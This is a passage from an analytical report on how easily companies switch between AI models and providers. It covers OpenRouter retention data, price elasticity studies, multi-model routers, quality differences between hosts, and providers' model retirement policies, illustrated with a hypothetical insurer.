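Aubakirova and colleagues drew these curves for eight models. The groups that kept about 40% at month five were the accounts that started on Claude 4 Sonnet in May 2025 and those that started on Gemini 2.5 Pro in June. The 40% figure is approximate, and *The Cinderella “Glass Slipper” Effect* (Aubakirova, 2025), an essay on the same data, puts Gemini at almost 35% at month five and Claude at roughly 40% at month four.

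The accounts that started using GPT-4o Mini in July 2024, when OpenAI released it, also stayed, but later groups left quickly. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 4 Maverick had no lasting group, yet the same study lists Gemini 2.0 Flash among the most heavily used models on OpenRouter. A model can lose most of the people who try it and still be heavily used if new people keep arriving or a few heavy users stay.

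The comparison between early and later groups is incomplete because the data end in November 2025, which is month five for people who started in June. No later Gemini group had reached month five by then, and for Claude only the June group had. Aubakirova contrasts the June users of Gemini 2.5 Pro with those who started in September or October, but the data cover only one month after October.

Two DeepSeek models lost some users who later came back. Retention rose around month three among accounts that started on DeepSeek R1 in April 2025, and around month two among those that started on DeepSeek V3-0324 in July. Aubakirova and colleagues suggest that these users had tried other models and found DeepSeek better for their work. But role-play, casual chat and entertainment often made up more than two-thirds of DeepSeek's tokens, and people can stop role-playing for a month without trying another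 model. If these users did try rivals, they switched twice within a few months, so neither DeepSeek nor the rivals can have been very hard for them to leave.

### Why the early groups might have stayed

Aubakirova and colleagues call their explanation the "glass slipper" effect. Developers have jobs that no existing model does well or cheaply enough, and they try each new model on them. When one works, they build their software and habits around it. Switching then takes a lot of work, so they stay even after newer models come out. Developers who haven't found a fit keep switching models. On this account, later users leave sooner because most of the people whose problem the model solves have already adopted it.

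The study did not directly test whether users stayed because a model fit their problems. The researchers had no access to the text of prompts, so they could not check what problems the loyal users had or whether earlier models had failed at them. They inferred the fit from the same retention it is supposed to explain.

Claude 4 Sonnet is an awkward example for them because Demirer and colleagues found that it largely replaced Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Many of the May users had probably been using Claude already, so Claude 4 was not the first model to solve their problem. The older version had not locked them in, since they left it almost at once, but they may still have been tied to the Claude family.

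GPT-4o Mini doesn't clearly fit the explanation either, because it was a small, cheap model and OpenAI already sold the more capable GPT-4o. It could have been the first model to do some jobs at an acceptable price, which would fit. But Gemini 2.0 Flash was also fast and cheap, and none of its groups of users stayed with it.

Another possibility is that early users differ from later ones. People who try a model in its first weeks probably follow releases closely and already use AI heavily, so they might stay longer with any model. Gemini's June group may be an extreme case. Developers were using Gemini 2.5 Pro on OpenRouter in April, so the study probably counted the final version, which Google released in June, as a new model. If so, many of its "first" users would already have tested a preview and known it suited them.

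*The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski, 2026) uses licensed records of millions of OpenRouter accounts from January 2024 to April 2026. It defines an account as "seasoned" if it first appeared at least 13 weeks earlier, had been active in at least eight previous weeks and had made at least 20 requests. Among seasoned accounts that tried a new model, 6.9% were using it in the twelfth week, compared with 4.4% of other accounts.

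Experienced users are therefore more likely to stay, but experience probably doesn't explain the whole gap between early and later users. If all the early users were experienced, none of the later ones were, and the same ratio held for monthly figures, 40% retention among early users would correspond to about 26% among later ones. But Aubakirova writes that nearly all the autumn users of Gemini 2.5 Pro disappeared.

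### Upgrades count as losses

The curves follow one version of a model, so a user who upgrades counts as lost. For example, if 100 developers start using version 1 in January, the provider releases version 2 in February, and only ten developers still use version 1 by June, the other 90 count as lost even if they moved to version 2.

| Month | Still using version 1 | Still with the provider if the rest upgraded | Still with the provider if the rest chose a rival |
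|---|---|---|---|
| January (month 0) | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| March (month 2) | 60 | 100 | 60 |
| June (month 5) | 10 | 100 | 10 |

If 10 of 100 developers still use version 1 at month five, its retention is 10%, whether the other 90 upgraded to the provider's newer version or switched to a rival. The retention figure therefore doesn't show whether the provider kept all its customers or lost 90% of them.

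Upgrading could also help explain why later groups shrank faster. Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 at the end of September 2025. Developers who started on Claude 4 Sonnet in May had four months before a newer Sonnet came out, while those who started in September had a few weeks at most. The September group would have shrunk sooner even if everyone had stayed with Anthropic. This explanation fits Gemini 2.5 Pro less well, because Google did not release its successor until mid-November.

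Borri and colleagues also measured retention by provider, which means that switching from one Claude model to another does not count as leaving. They followed accounts for twelve weeks after their first use of any model from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta or OpenAI. Depending on the provider, 6% to 13% were active in the twelfth week, with Anthropic highest at 12.8%. The figure for individual models was about 5%. Counting upgrades as losses makes customers look less loyal than they are, but most newcomers still stop using the provider, at least through OpenRouter. Between 42% and 59% did not use it again in those twelve weeks. Most of these users were probably trying it out and had no established work to move.

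The two sets of figures are not exactly comparable, because the groups for individual models include a provider's existing customers trying another of its models, while the groups for providers contain only newcomers. The weekly figures are also much stricter than the monthly 40%. A developer who uses Claude every other week would be active in every month but could easily miss the twelfth week. Neither study tracks developers who leave OpenRouter to buy Claude directly from Anthropic. OpenRouter's fee gives developers a reason to do that once their spending grows, so some of Anthropic's best customers may be counted as lost.

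Spending stayed with providers more than with model versions. Borri and colleagues found that, in the last 90 days of the data, an average of 35% of the ten top-earning models were still in the top ten twelve weeks later, compared with 80% of the ten top-earning providers.

Investors have also used the 40% figure to argue that there is little lock-in. Tunguz (2026) compares it with the roughly 90% of customers that business software companies keep through the first five months, and concludes that start-ups build on whichever model is winning and switch the next month. But business software customers normally get new versions under the same subscription, so the figure comparable to the 40% would be the share of them still using the release they started with.

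To separate these explanations, researchers would have to record where people go when they leave a model. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* found older open-weight versions still in use on another platform. It suggests that a version may remain in use because a company has already tested it and tuned prompts for it, but says that proving this would also require following groups of users as they migrate. Borri and colleagues' records could be used for this because they list each account's daily use of each model.

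### Two price estimates for two different choices

If customers are free to leave, a lower price elsewhere should attract some of them. Economists measure this response with the price elasticity of demand, the percentage change in use associated with a 1% rise in price. An elasticity of −1 means that a 10% price cut is associated with about 10% more use.

Aubakirova and colleagues found that use hardly varied with price. Models that cost 10% less had only 0.5% to 0.7% more use, an elasticity of −0.05 to −0.07. Demirer and colleagues' preferred estimate is −1.11, which is 16 to 22 times as large and implies about 11% more use for a 10% price cut.

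The first estimate comes from a line drawn through a chart of different models' average price and total use, so it doesn't track how use changed when a model's price changed. For example, Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost about 13 times as much per token as Gemini 2.0 Flash and still had about one and a half times the use. People may have paid more because Claude was better at their work, and Anthropic might still have lost customers if it had raised its price. Since better models tend to cost more, the line mixes the effect of price with the effect of quality and comes out nearly flat. Aubakirova and colleagues may be right to infer from it that providers of closed models have pricing power for important work, but the chart cannot establish this.

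Demirer and colleagues compared hosts selling the same open-weight model. If two companies both run DeepSeek V3 and one cuts its price, a customer who moves to the cheaper host keeps the same model and probably the same prompts, so switching is much easier than replacing Claude with Gemini. OpenRouter also picks the host, partly by price, for customers who have not specified one, and the researchers acknowledge that this may account for some of the response to price. They left out closed models because hosts charge almost the same for them.

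Borri and colleagues repeated the analysis with their more detailed data on open-weight models:

| What the estimate compares | Demirer and colleagues | Borri and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| All models and hosts on the same day | −0.55 | −0.45 |
| The same, after allowing for lasting differences between models | −1.08 | −1.17 |
| Hosts of the same model on the same day, after allowing for each host's usual popularity | −1.11 | 0.28 |

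The estimates in the first row do not account for quality, and Demirer and colleagues call theirs biased. The two studies' estimates are close in the second row but not in the third, which is the strictest comparison. The 0.28 estimate has a plausible range of about −0.4 to 1.0, so it is consistent with no response to price but not with −1.11. The studies cover different periods, which may explain some of the difference. The summary of the 2026 journal version by Demirer and colleagues does not include an elasticity.

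Advertised prices are also an imperfect measure of what customers pay. Demirer and colleagues used list prices when they reported a flat average price for 2025. Borri and colleagues, who could see actual payments, found that the average price fell by about 30% over the same period.

Neither elasticity measures how readily customers would leave a provider over price. A strong price response among hosts could come from companies that move their DeepSeek requests to cheaper hosts but cannot replace DeepSeek itself. Changing hosts would not help them if the model were unsafe. Lisk's estimates of substitution between rival products are a closer measure of customers' readiness to leave a provider, and they were low.

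### From developers to large companies

Aubakirova and colleagues say their data do not cover enterprise use. Borri and colleagues estimate that OpenRouter handles about 2% of the world's AI tokens, and 70% of its accounts have used at least two providers.

Most OpenRouter users abandon a model within weeks, but changing models is unusually easy there, so this is very weak evidence that a bank could do the same. Evidence that users stay applies better to large companies, because if some developers become attached to a model even where leaving is this easy, large companies probably do too. In both cases, though, they may stay just because they are satisfied with the model.

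An application is closer to a company's working system than an account is, since an account may belong to someone trying out models for fun. In April 2026, only 35.8% of applications on OpenRouter used more than one model, down slightly from 38.3% in January 2025. The median application sent all its tokens to one model, much as most firms on Azure relied on one model for nearly all their work. An application could still switch models from month to month, but Borri and colleagues do not report how often applications do so.

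## Multi-model routing: what it can replace and what it cannot

A router is software that decides which model or host receives each request. It lets an engineer change an application's model by editing one setting, but getting the application to work as well as before can take much longer. *Swapping AI models is easier said than done* (Marshall, 2026) reports that only 13% of companies that had replaced the model in a working application found the change almost as simple as editing a setting.

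### How a router handles a request

If the insurer from the first section added a router, its software would send claim letters there instead of straight to Anthropic. It would use one standard format, whichever model summarised the letters. OpenRouter's format is compatible with OpenAI's API, according to IT之家's *全球最大 AI 聚合平台 OpenRouter 正式并入 Stripe* (2026), so software written for GPT needs little change to use it.

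The router then needs a model. The insurer can name one in the request, and the router simply passes the letter on. It can also write a rule, such as sending letters of under a page to a cheap model and everything else to Claude. Or the router can use a classifier, a program trained on past requests to predict how well each model would handle a new one. One common design picks the cheapest model whose predicted quality is high enough:

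choose the model *m* with the lowest cost(*m*, *x*), provided that predicted quality(*m*, *x*) ≥ *q*

Here *x* is the request and *q* is a minimum score that the insurer sets. If the classifier scores Claude at 0.97 for this letter and a small model at 0.93, the router sends the letter to the small model when the minimum is 0.90 and to Claude when it is 0.95. Goldman (2026), in *Why every company wants an AI model router right now*, describes a router from the start-up Not Diamond that chooses a model again at each step of an agent's task, based partly on the conversation so far.

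Next, the router picks a host if the model has more than one, then sends the request. If the host is down or the insurer has hit its rate limit (a cap on how much a customer can send in a given time), the router can try the next host or model on a list.

Calls fail often enough for this to matter. Datadog's *State of AI Engineering* draws on records from more than a thousand companies that use Datadog's software to monitor their AI applications. In February 2026, 5% of their calls to models failed, and rate limits caused 60% of the failures. In March, 2% failed, and rate limits caused nearly a third.

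But this kind of fallback responds only to failed calls. If Claude returned a fluent summary that left out the claimant's injury, the call would count as a success and the router would pass the summary on. Someone at the insurer would have to notice the problem and decide to use another model.

### Which kinds of routing reduce dependence on a provider

| Purpose of routing | Example | Effect on the insurer's dependence on Anthropic |
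|---|---|---|
| Matching models to tasks | Claude reads letters and Gemini assesses photographs | None for the letters |
| Cutting costs | A small Claude model reads short letters and a large one reads disputed claims | None, unless the cheaper model comes from another provider |
| Surviving outages | GPT reads the letters when Claude is unavailable | Lower, if GPT does the work well enough |
| Choosing a host | The insurer reaches Claude through Amazon when Anthropic's API is slow | Lower for access to Claude, but none for the model itself |

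Cost is the main reason for the current interest in routers. Goldman describes companies whose coding agents worked for hours on expensive models and ran up unbudgeted bills. Companies that route requests told Goldman they saved up to 30%, and Ramp, which began selling its own router in August 2026, advertises savings of 40%.

Routing can save a company money without reducing its dependence on a provider. Ramp's *Introducing Router.com* describes a coding agent that used a cheaper model, Luna, for 58 steps and a stronger one, Sol, for the last five. Sol is an OpenAI model, and Luna appears to be one too. Ramp's router can also send requests to a provider's discounted service whenever it is running as fast as the standard one, but the work stays with the same provider. Even when the cheaper model comes from a rival, the company learns only that the rival can do its easy work, and it may still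 have nowhere else to send the hard work.

Routing for outages is the kind most relevant to entrenchment, and some companies recently had reason to want it. Florian Douetteau, the chief executive of Dataiku, told Goldman that restrictions on access to Anthropic's Fable model in 2026 made customers reconsider relying on one provider. Douetteau, who has a commercial interest in telling this story, recalled a chief information officer who learned late on a Friday that a model behind a critical process might not be available on Monday.

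### The same model can work differently on another host

Switching hosts should be the safest kind of routing because the model stays the same. *You Cannot Pick a Provider from the Price List* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) tested this by sending the same tasks for six open-weight models to competing hosts through an aggregator, with fallbacks turned off so that each answer came from a known host.

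Every host of each model scored 100% at classifying the sentiment of a text, but on multi-step maths, eleven hosts of Llama 3.3 70B scored between 40% and 75%. Some of the tests were small, and the best and worst of eleven scores will partly reflect luck, so the true gap is probably narrower. However, in larger tests of 100 to 150 questions, He and colleagues found one host of the same model that was close to normal on general knowledge but failed badly at multi-step reasoning.

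Hosts differ because they run the model in different ways. For example, many store its weights with fewer digits to save memory, which can make the answers worse. Customers can't easily tell how accurate a host is. Two hosts that advertise the same number of digits can differ sharply in accuracy. The researchers also found almost no correlation between a host's price and its accuracy (+0.05), though more expensive hosts were faster.

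He and colleagues counted a host as meeting their quality standard if it scored within five percentage points of the best host for the same model and task. The cheapest host missed this standard in 5 of 18 combinations of model and task. They then added a router that chose between a small and a large model before choosing a host. Always taking the cheapest host sent 56% of general knowledge questions and 58% of programming problems to hosts below the standard. Choosing hosts by their test results reduced both figures to zero and raised the cost by about 3% for the knowledge questions and 19% for the programming problems.

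These test results went out of date quickly. When the researchers repeated their measurements 13 days later, the cheapest host that was accurate and reliable enough had changed in 4 of 17 comparable cases. Over the following 30 days it changed in 2 of 18. Hosts had become unavailable, recovered, imposed rate limits, left the market or, occasionally, got worse without notice.

A company using an open-weight model can switch hosts if its current one fails, but it has to test the new host on its own tasks first. Moving from Claude to GPT would need at least as much testing, because the model itself changes.

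### Many models, but few routing platforms

Datadog found that over 70% of organisations used three or more models, and that the share using more than six had nearly doubled. The same page quotes Alex Atallah, co-founder of OpenRouter, saying that "around 70%" of teams run three or more. Atallah gives no source and may be repeating Datadog's own result, so the two figures shouldn't count as independent evidence.

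Datadog's 70% figure is based on the number of models used, and all three could come from one provider. Its provider figures are more modest evidence that companies use several providers. In a year, the share of organisations using OpenAI fell from 75% to 63%, while Google's share rose by 20 percentage points and Anthropic's by 23. The three shares therefore add up to at least 106%, so at least a few organisations must use more than one provider. The number using OpenAI still more than doubled, because many more Datadog customers were running AI.

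Some of the variety comes from older models that companies have not yet removed. Claude Sonnet 4.6 reached 17% of organisations in its first month, but in March 2026, 19% were still using Sonnet 4.5 and 22% were still using GPT-4o. Sonnet 4.5 was only about six months old, so its continued use was not a sign of slow replacement. GPT-4o was nearly two years old and still appeared in more of the requests that Datadog examined than any other model.

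Keeping an old model can be a reasonable choice. OpenRouter's chief operating officer, Chris Clark, told Goldman that many tasks are already "intelligence-saturated", meaning that a smarter model wouldn't do them any better.

Payments to routing platforms are much rarer. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2*, a letter on spending in August 2026, found that 6.4% of businesses that paid for AI used a routing platform, or 3.6% of all businesses. Ramp used these payments to estimate how many businesses use open-source models, and warns that the estimate is probably too high because routing platforms also sell closed models. The figure is a more direct measure of routing itself.

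In *The AI Model Wars Are Creating a Market for Routers*, Iwuozor (2026) gives a much higher figure. In data from the accounting software company DualEntry, 20.8% of companies that bought AI in March 2026 paid OpenRouter. But every percentage for that month is a multiple of 1/24, which suggests a sample of only 24 companies, five of which paid OpenRouter. Ramp's figure deserves far more weight because it comes from tens of thousands of businesses.

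A company can use several models without a router, so the use of many models is consistent with the use of few routing platforms. The insurer might have an old search tool on GPT-4o, a letter summariser on Sonnet 4.5 and a new customer chatbot on Sonnet 4.6 because three teams chose models at different times. Each application always calls the model its team chose. Datadog would count the insurer among its 70%, even though the insurer has no way to move work between models.

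A company can also route between models without paying a routing platform. Goldman mentions LiteLLM, which companies run themselves, and says that Salesforce and Databricks are adding routing to products their customers already buy. Other companies write their own routers. *One in five enterprises can't stop a runaway AI agent's spending* (Plumb, 2026) reports that in a survey of 107 enterprises by the technology publication VentureBeat, a quarter said they controlled the cost of their agents by routing work to cheaper models. Datadog and Ramp also count different kinds of companies. Datadog's figures cover companies that monitor their own AI applications, while many of Ramp's customers only pay for a chatbot.

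Investors expect routing to grow. On 19 August 2026, the payments company Stripe announced that it had agreed to buy OpenRouter. The reported price was over $7 billion in Bloomberg's *Stripe Clinches Over $7 Billion Deal to Buy AI Firm OpenRouter* and over $8 billion in Axios' *Routing is coming for the frontier AI labs* (2026). Investors had valued OpenRouter at $1.3 billion in May. Its backers included Andreessen Horowitz and Menlo Ventures. Stripe completed the purchase on 10 November, according to FinWave Japan's *Stripe、AIモデル選択基盤「OpenRouter」の買収を完了、収益とコスト最適化を支援* (2026).

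OpenRouter handled about 790 trillion tokens in October, 37% more than in September. Bloomberg attributes its growth mainly to developers experimenting with different models as they build agents, which is different from moving an established application to another model.

### What stays behind when the model changes

In VentureBeat's October 2026 survey of people working on AI at companies with at least 100 employees, 47% said their company had replaced the model in a working AI system within the past year while keeping the application around it. Of these, 70% said the switch needed at least a few weeks of engineering beyond changing the model itself, and 36% said it needed more than a month.

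The new model performed as well as the old one or better in 55% of cases. In the other 45%, the company either had to rework the application or went back to its original model, and Marshall does not give separate figures for the two. The survey did not cover whether the new model came from a different provider, and many of these changes were probably upgrades within the same provider. If so, leaving a provider may well be harder than the figures suggest. The survey also did not cover which companies had a router, so its results cannot show whether routers make replacement easier.

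Prompts are one reason for the extra work. Datadog estimates that system prompts, the standing instructions that accompany each request, make up 69% of the text its customers send to models. Engineers usually refine these by trial and error against one model. The insurer might have told Claude to keep summaries short because Claude's ran too long, and with the same instruction GPT might leave out half the facts. Ben Kus, chief technology officer of the document-storage company Box, told Marshall that "a new model just maybe acts differently" in software that engineers have tailored to the old one.

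Kus expects the harness around the model to affect results more than the choice among the best models does, so Box now tests models and harnesses together. PayPal has cut back on fine-tuning partly because it would have to repeat the work for each new model.

A router can translate a tool request from one provider's format to another's, but it can't make the new model use the tool in the same way. Claude might look up the customer's policy before writing a summary, while its replacement might rely on the letter's description of the policy.

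The insurer would need good tests to catch this, but its existing tests may mainly cover mistakes that Claude tends to make. It may also be unable to move those tests from the old supplier. Stacklok's *How to thrive in a multi-model world* (2026), a software vendor's guide, warns that tests and records of past runs can accumulate in one vendor's system. It adds that customers may be unable to export an agent's memory accurately, and may have written their safety rules in a language that works in only one product.

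Moving permissions to another model requires human decisions as well as software changes. If a Claude agent can open medical records and approve payments of up to £500, someone at the insurer has to decide whether a GPT agent should have the same powers and whether OpenAI should receive the records. Staff also have habits to unlearn. A claims handler who has read Claude's summaries for a year knows which parts to check, but GPT's summaries may need checking in different places.

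Companies that know this can be reluctant to change models even when they could. Sudhanshu Bist, who runs platform engineering at the freelance marketplace Upwork, told VentureBeat that a small model could finish a coding challenge that a larger one had started. But in a production system, Bist would "probably stick to the existing model".

### A backup that handles 5% of requests

Suppose the insurer sends 10,000 letters a day through a router, with 95% going to Claude and 5% to GPT as a backup. On Azure, too, most firms with several models gave one of them over 90% of their tokens. The 500 letters a day that GPT reads show that the insurer's account and connection work. Before GPT could take over all the letters, the insurer would also have to prove that:

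- GPT can handle 20 times its usual load. OpenAI may have set the insurer's rate limit far below that, and if Claude is down for everyone, many other companies will want extra capacity at the same time.
- GPT can summarise the difficult letters. If the router gives it only short, routine ones, its good record says little about disputed claims.
- GPT can use every tool the job requires, with the right permissions. A backup that has only ever written summaries has not shown that it can update a claim file.
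- GPT can pick up cases that Claude has left half finished, including anything Claude had stored about them.
- The bill and the waiting time are acceptable at full volume.
- The two models will not fail together. Claude bought through Amazon is no backup for a fault in Claude, and neither model is any use if the insurer can reach them only through a router that is down.

Sending GPT a random 5% of letters would solve the problem of easy cases, but rare mistakes would still take a long time to find. If 2% of letters concern disputed claims, GPT would get about 10 of them a day, or 300 in 30 days. If staff checked all 300 and found no serious errors, the true error rate could still plausibly be as high as 1%, since a standard rule of thumb puts the upper limit at about 3/*n* after *n* cases without an error, with 95% confidence. At full volume GPT would process 200 disputed claims a day, so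 a 1% error rate would mean two serious errors a day.

The insurer could learn faster by copying real requests to GPT while Claude keeps doing the work. Ramp sells this as "shadow models". Its router compares cost and speed, and customers add their own quality checks. This works well for summaries but is harder with an agent that makes payments, because the copy must not pay anyone, so the test covers only what GPT proposes to do. At some point the insurer would have to run everything on GPT for a day to find out what fails.

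### Depending on the router or the agent platform

A company that sends all its requests through one router depends on that router as a supplier too. A basic router looks fairly easy to replace, and competitors are arriving quickly. Ramp launched its router on the day Stripe announced it was buying OpenRouter, and Meta is reportedly building one. *Stripe agrees to acquire OpenRouter for $8 billion* (Albergotti, 2026) suggests that OpenRouter's business could become a commodity. Clark disagrees, saying that a good router needs constant monitoring of thousands of model connections, which new competitors will find harder than they expect.

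Routers become harder to remove when they do more than pass requests along. Forrester's *Stripe Is Acquiring OpenRouter To Control The AI Consumption Layer* (2026) argues that OpenRouter influences which providers get work and collects usage and cost records that many companies struggle to assemble themselves. Stripe also processes payments for AI providers, so it now has a role in both selling and buying models. OpenRouter (2026) has promised to keep basing its routing decisions only on what is best for users, and says it wants a market where "no single model becomes the default by inertia".

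Companies could instead keep the router out of inertia. Varun Talwar, co-founder of the routing company Tetrate, told VentureBeat that some customers no longer care which model they get. Such a customer might change models easily every day, but if nobody there knows which model suits which job, it would have to work that out again before leaving the router. Axios says that routing turns models into "interchangeable commodities", which seems right for tasks where several models have passed the customer's tests. The 45% of replacements that led to rework or a return to the old model suggest that models are not interchangeable for many other tasks.

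A company that replaces its agent platform has more to rebuild, because the platform runs its agents, controls what each can access and determines what happens when a step fails. *69% of enterprises that install OpenAI's agent platform make it primary* (Marshall, 2026) reports on VentureBeat's August 2026 survey of 169 enterprises. OpenAI's platform was the primary one for 52 of the 75 enterprises that used it (69%), compared with 17 of 45 for Anthropic's (38%). Enterprises that used both count in both groups.

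The groups are small, so if the respondents were a random sample, the true rates could plausibly be from 58% to 79% for OpenAI and from 25% to 52% for Anthropic. These ranges do not overlap, so the gap is probably not due to chance. However, the respondents chose to take part and leaned towards mid-sized companies outside the technology industry.

The survey is much less useful for tracking change. Microsoft had the most primary users in April and May, Anthropic in June, Microsoft again in July and OpenAI in August. Companies can't have been rebuilding their agents that often, and Marshall notes that the sample changed each time. When Anthropic first appeared in the survey in February, its 5.7% share was four of 70 respondents, according to VentureBeat's *Claude's next enterprise battle is not models, it's the agent control plane*.

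A high primary rate also does not mean that a platform is hard to leave. Anthropic's platform may have a lower rate because many of its users adopted it recently, alongside one they already had. Plumb found that 85% of enterprises in an earlier survey wave used at least two such platforms, and about two-thirds planned to change platform within a year. The same respondents rated their current platforms 4.17 out of 5, so some may not carry out those plans.

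In the August survey, 44 of the 169 enterprises expected a model provider to run the main system controlling their agents by the end of 2026. If that system works only with the provider's own models, enterprises will have to replace it to use another provider's models, even if they have a router.

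## Model retirement: switches that customers do not choose

Some customers upgrade only because the provider has withdrawn the old version. The insurer from the first section used Claude Sonnet 4 to summarize its claim letters. Anthropic switched that model off on 15 June 2026, about 13 months after releasing it. Even if the insurer was satisfied with the model, it had to switch to another by then or stop getting summaries.

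Retirement limits how long a company can keep using one version of a closed model. It does much less to reduce the company's dependence on the provider, because the obvious replacement is that provider's next model.

### How much notice customers get

OpenAI promises at least six months' notice for its main models and three months for specialised ones, but may give as little as two weeks for early preview versions. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* promises at least 60 days' notice and gives each current model an earliest retirement date, usually a year after release. For most models on Azure, Microsoft sets the retirement date at launch, 18 months ahead, and grants no extensions.

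Google makes the weakest commitment. Its *Gemini deprecations* lists the earliest date it might retire each model and promises "advance notice" of the exact date, but doesn't specify how much.

| Provider and date of policy | Minimum notice | Minimum life | If the customer does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, November 2026 | 6 months for main models | None stated | Requests fail |
| Anthropic, December 2026 | 60 days | About a year | Requests fail |
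| Google (Gemini API), June 2026 | None stated | None stated | Requests fail or, in some recent cases, go to a newer model |
| Microsoft Azure, May 2026 | 60 days, with the date known from launch | Usually 18 months | Standard deployments move to a newer model, while those with reserved capacity stop working |

Four recent cases show how much the handling of model retirements varies. The dates for Gemini 2.5 Pro come from Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*, which copies Google's announcements.

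| Model | Released | Retirement announced | Withdrawn | Notice | Life |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 11 June 2026 | 11 December 2026 (scheduled) | 6 months | 16 months |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29 September 2025 | 30 September 2026 | 30 November 2026 | 2 months | 14 months |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 17 June 2025 | 2 November 2026 | 1 December 2026 | 29 days | 17 months |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 13 August 2026 | 8 October 2026 | 8 October 2026 | None | 8 weeks |

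Google retired Gemini 3.7 Flash before the model's introductory price was due to expire at the end of December. Customers of Gemini 2.5 Pro had known since at least June that it might be retired in mid-October. On 18 September, however, Google told them that the 2.5 models were "not deprecated" and would remain available until further notice. It gave that notice six weeks later.

OpenAI has also fallen short of its own policy. It announced on 14 October that it will remove GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 from its API on 14 January 2027, giving customers three months' notice instead of six. The policy allows less notice for safety or compliance reasons, but OpenAI lists no such reason for these models. Anthropic has kept its promise, but it now gives less notice than it used to. It gave about six months for Claude 2 and Claude Opus 3, but only 60 to 62 days for every retirement it has announced since December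 2025. Anthropic says it retires models to free up capacity for new ones.

Hosts can retire a model before its developer does, so a company can sometimes gain time by changing host. In June 2026, Microsoft planned to retire GPT-4.1 on Azure on 14 October, three months before OpenAI's own retirement date. T-Systems' *Scheduled for Retirement* lists 30 November 2026 as the last day for Claude Sonnet 5, which Anthropic will keep selling until at least the end of June 2027.

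Customers notice when a retired model stops working. Make's *Anthropic Claude model deprecations on June 15, 2026* warned users of its automation software that any automation still calling Claude Sonnet 4 or Opus 4 would fail after that date. Google's newer approach avoids this by sending the request to another model. If the insurer's software had requested Gemini 3.7 Flash on 9 October, it would have received a summary from Gemini 3.8 Flash, which the insurer might never have tested. Microsoft lets customers with standard deployments choose between an automatic upgrade and a deployment that stops working. A company that has certified a process on one version may well prefer the deployment that stops working.

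Forced upgrades make upgrade rates harder to interpret. If every version lasted 14 months, a company that always waited until the last day would still have to upgrade at least once every 14 months, so at least 86% of such companies (12/14) would upgrade in any given year. Forced upgrades probably had less effect on Menlo Ventures' figure of 66% for the year to mid-2025, because some older versions lasted much longer. Claude Opus 3, for example, was available for 22 months.

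### The work of moving an application

The insurer would have to start by testing the replacement. OpenAI advises customers to run representative requests through both models and compare the answers, speed and cost before moving any real work. A small test can easily miss a drop in quality. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two success rates, *p*₁ and *p*₂, at the usual 5% significance level, the number of letters each model must summarise is roughly:

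*n* = 7.84 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

If the old model gets 98% of summaries right and the new one 96%, *n* is about 1,140. With only 100 letters, the insurer would expect two errors from the old model and four from the new one, a difference that could easily be chance. Somebody also has to judge whether each summary is right.

If the new model does worse, Google's *Gemini migration guide* recommends revising the prompts or fine-tuning the model until it matches the old one. OpenAI's customers are losing the option to fine-tune, as even existing users of its self-serve fine-tuning will be unable to train new models from 6 January 2027. GPT-4.1 and all fine-tuned versions of it will stop working on 14 January. OpenAI also set 30 November 2026 as the closing date for Evals, its tool for testing models, so some customers have had to move their tests as well as their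 applications.

A replacement model can also require changes to settings and tool calls. Google's list of changes between Gemini 2.5 Pro and 3.8 Flash includes a new setting for how much the model reasons, stricter checks on tool calls, and the removal of the settings that control randomness. An application that relied on the old behaviour could break on 1 December even though Google redirected its requests. Anthropic's newer models also reject custom randomness settings. If the insurer had set randomness to zero to keep its summaries consistent, its requests would return errors until an engineer removed the setting.

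Errors like these are easy to find, but other changes are harder to notice. news.baeke.info (2026), describing Microsoft's six-phase migration process, warns that a new model can write longer and more hedged summaries, leave out data fields or call tools in a different order without changing the error rate. Suppose the insurer's software uses a field called "injury" to send serious claims to a specialist. If the new model sometimes omits the field, some serious claims would go to the ordinary queue, and the insurer might first hear of it from a claimant.

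For some customers, any change in a model's behaviour is a problem. In a forum post titled *Regarding the deprecation schedule for gemini-3.1-flash-lite-preview on the Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform*, a company says its system makes decisions based on the model's output, so even minor changes pose "a serious risk to the entire system". The company had built the system on a preview version, a practice that OpenAI and Microsoft advise against for important work.

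The insurer would also have to repeat its security and compliance checks, and the replacement may not pass. *Gemini 2.5 Flash migration path preserving Canadian data residency in northamerica-northeast1* comes from the operator of a family wellness app that must process its data in Canada. Google gave notice that the old model's status would change in October 2026, but the recommended replacements appeared to run only in the US, the EU or Google's global network. According to Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes*, Gemini 3.8 Flash became available for processing in Canada on 9 November.

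Finally, the insurer should move a small share of letters first and keep watching for changes after moving the rest. All of this has to fit within the notice period. In VentureBeat's October 2026 survey, 36% of companies that had replaced a model needed more than a month of engineering, which is longer than Google gave customers of Gemini 2.5 Pro. On Azure, customers with reserved capacity may get only about 30 days to test the replacement in their own region. Tight deadlines may be one reason most migrations in Zapier's survey went badly.

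Moving to another provider takes the same steps, usually with more rewriting and a new contract. But retirement makes leaving cheaper relative to staying with the same provider. Suppose it would cost the insurer £20,000 to move to the next Claude model and £50,000 to move to GPT. While the old Claude model is still available, GPT has to be worth at least £50,000 more to the insurer than the old model to justify the move. Once Anthropic retires the old model, the insurer has to pay for a move either way, so GPT has to be worth only £30,000 more than the new Claude.

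Providers make it easiest to stay. Every replacement model that OpenAI and Anthropic recommend is one of their own, and Google's redirection keeps customers on Gemini unless they act. None of the surveys or usage data covered so far shows how many companies have left a provider when it retired a model.

### Old open-weight versions stay in use

Customers often keep an old version for as long as they can, as Datadog found with GPT-4o. With open-weight models, the provider cannot stop them. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* uses a sample of requests from October to December 2025, collected through AI Ping, a service run by the researchers' company. DeepSeek's V3 and R1, both about a year old, together received 32% of the requests across the 16 model families shown, while the newer V3.2 received about 25%. Qwen's older reasoning model, QwQ-32B, also stayed in use after Qwen3-32B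 came out.

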